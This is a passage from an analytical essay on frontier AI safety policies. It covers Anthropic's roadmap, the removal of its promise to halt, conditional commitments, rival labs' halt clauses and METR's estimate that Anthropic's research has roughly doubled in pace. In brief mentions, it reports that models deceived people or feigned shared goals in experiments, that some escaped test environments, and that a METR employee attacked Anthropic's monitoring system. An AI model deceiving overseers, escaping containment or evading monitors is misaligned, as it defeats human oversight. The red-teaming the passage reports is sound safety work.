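| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Check training data and models against Claude's published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
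| Find jailbreaks better than the public reward program does | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
| Carry out most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

This record is better than a skeptic might have predicted for goals that nobody can enforce. The jailbreak result is the most convincing because Anthropic had chosen the comparison in advance. It tested its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other, taking a day or two compared with the weeks or months people had taken.

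The secure workplace goal shows why flexibility is useful and how it can weaken a commitment. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The delay was probably sensible, and the work changed the company's mind about the important question of feasibility. But when a goal carries no penalty, a developer under pressure can keep postponing it because there is always more urgent work.

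Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's principles 18 days after its target date. The company had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. The review may well have been redundant. But after the classifier gap, Anthropic has reason to confirm that a check that finds nothing is working before dropping it, for instance by planting some bad data and seeing whether the review finds it.

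The remaining target dates look late. Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But it declared this threshold met about seven months before the target date for its main security goal. The public cannot judge how much this matters because Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

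Williams and Freund think the roadmap makes it easier to assess whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. They suggest that the company could also promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the goals. That would suit research well, because a company can guarantee how many people will work on a problem even when it can't guarantee a result by a certain date.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

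OpenAI was much better prepared for High cyber capability, which it had planned for months ahead, than for Critical, whose requirements it wrote only in the summer of 2026. It had promised to halt until it had specified a safeguard, which let it put off specifying one until the weeks when delay was most damaging.

Google DeepMind has given outsiders less information to judge whether its safeguards are ready. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was below its weapons threshold, so it did not have to show that the full response was ready.

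Anthropic had no cyber threshold and also had to improvise. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company held Claude Mythos 5 back from general release until Claude Fable 5's safeguards were ready. Safeguards also need work once people are using them. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests and checked that it still generally caught the harmful ones.

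### Rehearsals

Bolton and Prescott want staffs to rehearse common decisions before they have to make them. The best example from an AI developer is the trial that Anthropic ran before activating ASL-3. Anthropic put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that didn't require them, and paid outsiders for universal jailbreaks. It reports that this and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective ones, which it found ways to fix. The trial could expose flaws safely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less dangerous than the model the classifiers were meant for.

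Anthropic has also practiced writing the case for going ahead. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk from misaligned models "as practice" for obligations that might come later. It was published with an internal review and one by METR. Four months later the company made regular risk reports part of its policy. In February and March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

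These exercises tested the classifiers, monitoring and paperwork. Rehearsing the decision would also require the executives. The rehearsal could begin with a report that a universal jailbreak is circulating, or that the filters have been off for a month on a model with millions of users. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then have a few hours to choose between restricting the model and leaving it in service, using only orders their staff had already drafted.

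## The promise to halt and what would follow a halt

Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to write procedures for three emergencies and run exercises to check that it was ready for them. The emergencies were a severe jailbreak, a security incident involving the model weights, and a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold. The current policy doesn't promise any exercises, and Anthropic has also withdrawn the commitment to halt that made the exercise for pausing training necessary.

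A halt means stopping or delaying training or deployment until the safeguards are adequate. In military terms it is a branch, the course a developer takes if it reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. It also needs a sequel, because the developer will have to decide when to resume, or what to do if it can never resume.

### What Anthropic promised

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. The promise covered training as well as release, because an unreleased model could be stolen or could escape during internal use. Anthropic expected the next level's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", possibly within a year or two.

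Anthropic's policy allowed almost no exceptions based on competitors' behavior. The company could move a model to a lower safety level if society's defenses improved, but not because other companies' language models were just as dangerous. Williams and Freund found one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help defend against it.

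Anthropic greatly widened the exception in a footnote in October 2024. The 2023 exception had applied only when Anthropic faced something close to an enemy, but now an ordinary competitor could trigger it. The competitor only had to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

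The May 2025 policy also contained fairly detailed orders for a halt. If a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the company would respond as follows:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If those measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and put a weaker one in its place. If the problem was the security of the weights, it would delete them.
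3. Meanwhile, it would pause the training of any model that had become at least as capable, until the security standard was in place and was sufficient for the new model.

Anthropic thought it would rarely need the second step. The company could redeploy a withdrawn model once it met the standard for deployment, and could resume training once the weights were secure, even if the misuse filters were unfinished. A military staff would recognize this as a prepared branch, with an order, someone responsible for the decision and a condition for resuming. But it covered only ASL-3. The ASL-4 safeguards were still undefined, so nobody could have said what would end a halt at that level.

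Version 3.0 removed the promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic no longer described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the old commitments "implied", and Williams and Freund report some disagreement about how strong they were. "Implied" is too weak for the 2023 sentence, which used the verb "commit". It fits the higher levels better, where Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards it had not yet defined.

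Williams and Freund add that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it never needed a policy to do.

### The case for removing the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that a developer that halts alone gives up its lead to less careful ones. It also explained why it no longer expected others to join it. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models become available before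 such trials end. Meanwhile, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year. He says a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal when he helped develop these policies in 2023. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without halting development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. He thought that if Anthropic halted alone, its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit, and Anthropic would look alarmist because it could not prove the danger.

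This argument is strong against a halt of years but much weaker against one of weeks. Anthropic showed this in November, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence about a company's position in a race, but it suggests that investors did not think a short delay would be ruinous. The old policy set no limit on the length of a halt, and Anthropic could have added one instead of removing the promise.

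Karnofsky's other main argument is that a promise the company would not keep was distorting its judgment. He says it created pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, and that it also affected planning. In his account, the goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that staff could either attempt long-shot projects or improve security gradually and hope that models would reach the thresholds late.

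Later events fit this account. In November 2026, nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic declared that its automated-research threshold had been met. The closest threshold in the old policy required at least protection against theft by states, which Anthropic does not have. Under the old rule, the company would probably have had to halt, invoke its exception or rewrite the policy in a hurry. Nobody can know whether its executives would have made the same declaration if it could have forced a halt. If they had, the promise would have begun to matter around then.

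Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI partly contradicted him within six months, when it paused some of its work on Astra.

Karnofsky relies on public goals in place of the halt. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews will still motivate people. He also thinks an achievable target can motivate them more than an impossible one, as a runner may run faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic completed its jailbreak-finding goal early, which supports his view. The main security goal is a harder test because missing its date will not stop the company from training a new model.

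### The case for keeping it

Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models against state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy set clear conditions for a pause. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

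For thezvi, the promise was half of a bargain. Many people worried about AI accepted that Anthropic would keep building stronger models because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has already benefited from that acceptance, which included support from outsiders and from people deciding where to work.

The argument from reliance supports a duty to give notice before weakening a commitment, but it does not show that Anthropic should halt. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and thezvi prefers an open repeal to a quiet breach. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling for other reasons, yet he considers the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. Anthropic has slightly weakened its promise of notice. In 2025 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but its policy now allows it to publish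 them on the same day. Several months' notice would give employees and officials time to object, and an exception for emergencies would keep the requirement workable.

The other loss was a public signal. Williams and Freund argue that because halting is expensive, a halt would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have moved others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a risk report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and goes ahead anyway. Karnofsky, however, expected a lone halt to look like a false alarm.

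Karnofsky was writing about the politics of early 2026, which have since changed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November election shaped partly by voters' hostility to AI, after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from test environments. People would probably take an alarm more seriously now. Karnofsky allowed for this. He thinks halting alone could become the right choice, but doubts that anyone can write down the conditions in advance.

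He does have a private document on the circumstances he thinks would call for one, and he may make a version public. That would be worthwhile even if the conditions were rough and bound nobody. A military staff also expects its branch plans to be wrong in places, and circulates them so that others can find the mistakes.

### GovAI's three options

In an analysis on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund reduce Anthropic's choice to three options. It could keep the promise and halt, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They favor the last. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They became more positive after studying the risk reports and the roadmap. They also admit that they are less worried than others partly because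 they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They reject keeping the promise and halting because Anthropic would fall behind and, in the company's view, lose its ability to do safety research. Like Karnofsky's argument, this one depends on how long the halt lasts. It also depends on which work stops, since a company that pauses the training of its next model can still do safety research on the models it has.

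They reject using the exception because of the temptation to understate marginal risk. That temptation remains after the rewrite, but Anthropic now has to disclose more. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

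Dropping the promise is probably the best of the three, but there were other possibilities, including a limited halt. A developer could promise that if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, it would stop training more capable models for 60 days, publish its evidence, and resume only with its board's approval. A company could plausibly keep such a promise, and the halt would cost it enough to attract attention. The halt would not make an unsafe model safe, and the company might simply wait out the 60 days. But outsiders could check that it had stopped, and directors would have to take responsibility for the decision to resume.

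Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done more to promote it. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in June the company asked for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, while repeating that a lone slowdown could backfire. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

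### The conditional commitments in Appendix A

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic replaced the general promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it must do | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is alone in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead |
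| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does | Matching them, as far as Anthropic can tell |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | *Blank:* delay is not necessarily required |

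The most likely situation falls between the first two rows, with several companies close together and at least one of them unable to show that its models are safe. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because one fast competitor is enough to cancel the first commitment and one careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel the second. Anthropic has therefore promised to halt mainly where halting would set it back least. This follows from its view of competition, but it leaves the public without a promise to halt during a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

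Even a clear lead may not give Anthropic enough time to finish its safeguards. Suppose it is two months ahead and needs six months to finish them. Its duty to delay would last at most two months, and perhaps less, because the duty ends once the lead is no longer significant. Anthropic could then continue with about a third of the safeguard work done. Engineers who expected this would also be tempted to choose the safeguards they could finish in two months over those that mattered most.

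Anthropic decides for itself whether a condition holds. A competitor could dispute the decision, but only by revealing something about its own unreleased models. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could check what Anthropic's models can do, and perhaps whether its evidence about other companies is sound. They would need similar access at other companies to confirm which one was ahead. An evaluator working inside several companies could report that one had a clear lead without revealing that company's methods.

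Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem. He opposed a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors' safeguards, because that rule could force an expensive halt that nobody thought useful.

### Halt clauses at other developers

OpenAI has the bluntest halt clause of the current frameworks compared here. Read literally, though, its halt at the Critical level ends once the company has specified the safeguards it needs, even if it has built none of them. OpenAI went further with Astra, moving research onto more secure systems before resuming it. A revised framework could likewise require the safeguards to be working before development continues. For models at the High level, OpenAI delays deployment but not development.

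Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more discretion. It allowed other measures instead of a pause, so the company could continue development without breaking its own rule. Version 3.1 makes release depend on an acceptable remaining risk. That condition is sensible, but outsiders can't use it to predict when the company would stop.

The coding company Magic uses a public benchmark score as its first trigger, so outsiders can see when it should start looking for danger. They usually can't see this at the larger developers. However, outsiders still depend on Magic's own findings to know whether it should stop.

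Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially those about pausing. OpenAI's promised revision will be an early test of that concern. If OpenAI removes the words "halt further development", it should at least explain what it would do instead.

### What comes after a halt

A military force that halts an advance must still feed its troops, decide what would justify moving again, and plan for never doing so. An AI developer that halts must similarly decide which work continues, what evidence would end the halt, and what to do if its safeguards never become good enough.

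Frameworks give little detail on the work that continues during a halt. Anthropic's 2025 policy was clearer than most, since it paused only the training of models at least as capable as the one that needed protection. The halts of 2026 were also partial. OpenAI checked its safeguards on smaller training runs while its largest stayed on hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay covers pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, not all of its research and development.

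This reduces what a company loses by halting, but it also makes the halt less effective than its length suggests. If researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the model Anthropic starts in January may be more capable than the one it would have started in November. Anthropic has partly addressed this by reassigning staff. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders.

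Press accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped. Johnson describes a six-week delay of a release, while Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes a delay in training that leaves current models available. Amodei had in fact announced several measures, and each ends differently:

- Pretraining of the next model is due to start in January, but Anthropic may wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security.
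- General release of new frontier models waits until the company has improved its misuse classifiers, which it found were not good enough for more capable models.
- For one frontier model, Anthropic limited internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

These are reasonable conditions, but the announcement did not set a test for any of them. Under the 2025 policy, outsiders could at least read the standard that Anthropic had to meet before it resumed. Now they will learn only whether the company is satisfied in January. Before then, Anthropic could improve on this by publishing a short list of the security and alignment results it wants to see. It already publishes goals of this kind in its roadmap.

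The frameworks cover permanent failure least. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to addressing it, because it provided for deleting the weights of a model the company could not secure. But a company that deletes one model can train another, and the policy did not describe what Anthropic would do if the same problem kept returning. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of if-then commitment, potentially the largest Anthropic has made, but he does not describe what evidence would change the company's mind or what the company would do after stopping.

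*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes in more detail what would follow a halt. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then seek an international agreement to slow down. If they failed, and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

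Lifland has planned for both success and failure, as military planners do with a sequel. The trigger for resuming is the weak point, because a company or government that wanted to restart could easily decide that China was determined to race. The plan would need to settle in advance who made that judgment and how long the negotiators had. The plan also requires a government to act, because Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than one company could wait alone.

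### Triggers that have already passed

Some critics think the moment to halt has already come. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which developers would follow the rules that a careful person would have written in, say, 2020. Such a person might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments. On this view, companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

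The argument is right that people easily get used to warning signs. Behavior that would have alarmed many researchers in 2020 may now take up a few pages of a system card. But anyone who writes the list today already knows which milestones models have passed, and can choose those. A real list from 2020 might also have included abilities that turned out to be fairly harmless. The proposed halt also has no clear end, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and nobody has the authority to declare a consensus.

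Published commitments provide a fairer test, because companies wrote them without knowing what would happen. In 2023 Anthropic set a trigger for autonomous replication that required ASL-3 protections for any model that achieved a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A year later the company reduced this trigger to a checkpoint. In February 2026 it dropped its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that had become harder to rule out. OpenAI kept its Critical threshold but halted only part of the work on Astra.

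Developers responded to some triggers. Anthropic turned on its weapons safeguards before it was sure it needed them. In the less reassuring cases, a company changed the rule as its models approached the threshold, or interpreted the rule narrowly once it could no longer be sure a model was below the threshold. Some of these rule changes were probably right, since developers learn more about a danger as it gets closer.

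A developer could still revise its policy as it learns while making it less convenient to weaken. It could hold each model to the version in force when that model's training began, and apply any weaker version only to later models. A mistaken rule would then last for one generation of models, and the company could publish an exception if following the rule would do real harm. If Anthropic had done this, the February 2026 rewrite of its policy would not have loosened the rules for any model already in training.

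## Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

Few AI triggers have left as full a public record as Anthropic's automated-research threshold. The company revised the threshold twice between February and July 2026, so holding models to the rules in force when their training began would have mattered. Anthropic then estimated how close it was to the threshold, gave outsiders data to check its estimate, and declared the threshold met in November.

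The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better successor, abilities that developers expected to take years could arrive within months, before anyone has built safeguards for them.

### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic worries about AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and progress is easier to measure. Faster AI research could also bring on the other dangers very quickly.

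Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
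2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A company could meet these conditions while still needing most of its researchers.

Anthropic has struggled to word this threshold. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to automate entry-level research, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling. Version 3.0 dropped the lower level in February 2026. In April, version 3.1 changed how the company would judge whether it had met the remaining threshold. Anthropic called that update mostly clarification but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive.

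In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in AI progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because researchers had run out of easy improvements, and that AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the trend would look unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might well continue without accelerating. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI makes AI research faster and faster.

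That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet. The new wording took effect on July 8, one week before the cutoff date for the company's next risk report. A military staff can also refine its definition of "leaving the depot", but it should not do so when the launchers are about to move.

### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as making two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup" each year. Two years at that pace make an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), which a developer moving twice as fast would achieve in one year.

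The policy states that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In the same example, if AI doubled the pace at which methods improve but didn't affect the supply of chips, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Combined with the usual threefold growth in computing power, this would give a 27-fold scaleup, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their normal pace of improvement. Researchers might need to become more than three times as productive, because they also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

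Large productivity gains can therefore occur with a much smaller change in the pace of progress. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies about a researcher's total output. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree.

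According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay considered a gain of that size very unlikely in April 2026. By October, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal polls on the company's chat system how much faster the best internal model made them, and their average estimate was about 12 times. An engineer who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for the result. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

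### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, and models had saturated its best task-based tests.

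In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI, but it thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend through the first half of 2026.

The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a possibility the public version did not suggest.

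Anthropic turned on its weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. In August 2026 it could not rule out that the pace of its research had doubled, but it treated the automated-research threshold as not met. This did not break its policy, which does not apply a "cannot rule out" rule to automated research. Such a rule is especially useful, though, for a threshold that is hard to measure.

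In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's previous risk report had ignored the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The August report addressed this possibility, and METR could check the answer because Anthropic gave it the report's private version and a large amount of other internal data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagreed with how Anthropic had presented the acceleration. METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking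 it had not.

In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold scaleup in a year instead of an 81-fold one. No existing method could measure that difference reliably. Since METR describes the threshold as an early warning, a company this close had good reason to act as if it had crossed the threshold.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published a second, broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff examined Anthropic's work from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training,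 computing power and staffing, but did not ask to try the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees got access to it, so that unreleased models could count too.

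| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, and METR found that most alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

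AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR's narrower claim covered only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The interviews suggest how AI might help. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

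Even if METR's central figures are right, they are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in October. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace was only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. The policy also requires double the fastest sustained pace from the past, but METR compared October with an average that may include a slow stretch for Anthropic.

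Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate and still think that Anthropic was short of the threshold. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought it looked as though the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

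The policy's third condition, that acceleration will probably increase, requires a forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the question by breaking the feedback loop into three links:

- More capable models do more of the research. Davidson found this link much stronger than he had thought.
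- More research labor produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. Anthropic's twofold speedup rules out the strictest version of this objection, but a shortage could still develop later.
- More research effort produces more capable models. Davidson considered the evidence for this link only a little stronger than before.

He asked whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over all the research, even with a fixed supply of chips, and concluded that it "still could go either way". Anthropic's condition is easier to meet because it requires only that the present trend probably leads to some further acceleration. The evidence for the first link provides much of what is needed to show that.

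### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

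Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His reason for them has some force, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could accelerate the race the threshold is meant to warn of. But it applies to some kinds of evidence more than others. A competitor would learn much less about how to go faster from a forecast of a benchmark score than from a description of a training method.

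The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise little change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. In the port example, these models are like a depot that only the people inside can see into.

Anthropic has proposed public measures that might help. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If it published the figures regularly, outsiders could see whether AI's share of the research was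 rising, but not whether the whole effort was going twice as fast.

### The declaration in the share prospectus

Anthropic made its declaration in a prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage.

In the first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

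On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day, the company filed a third version of the prospectus, in which it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

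The system card and the prospectus can both be right, because the card describes one model and the prospectus describes a trend. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects, and this part of the rule worked well as a trigger. Benchmark scores reflect the pace of research some months earlier, when staff were building the models being tested. A company that waited for the scores would act too late, as would a commander who waited for the first rocket to land on the bridge.

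The forecast in the filing does not specify which future models it covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Other estimates had been rising through the fall. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from a later one for a Haiku model, both before METR's 1.9. But five days before the declaration, METR still described much of the evidence as open to several interpretations.

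Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company has good reason to be careful in a prospectus, since investors can sue over misleading statements. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell the public promptly when it meets a threshold, and people who follow AI safety do not usually look for such news in the risk factors of a share offering.

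### What the policy called for

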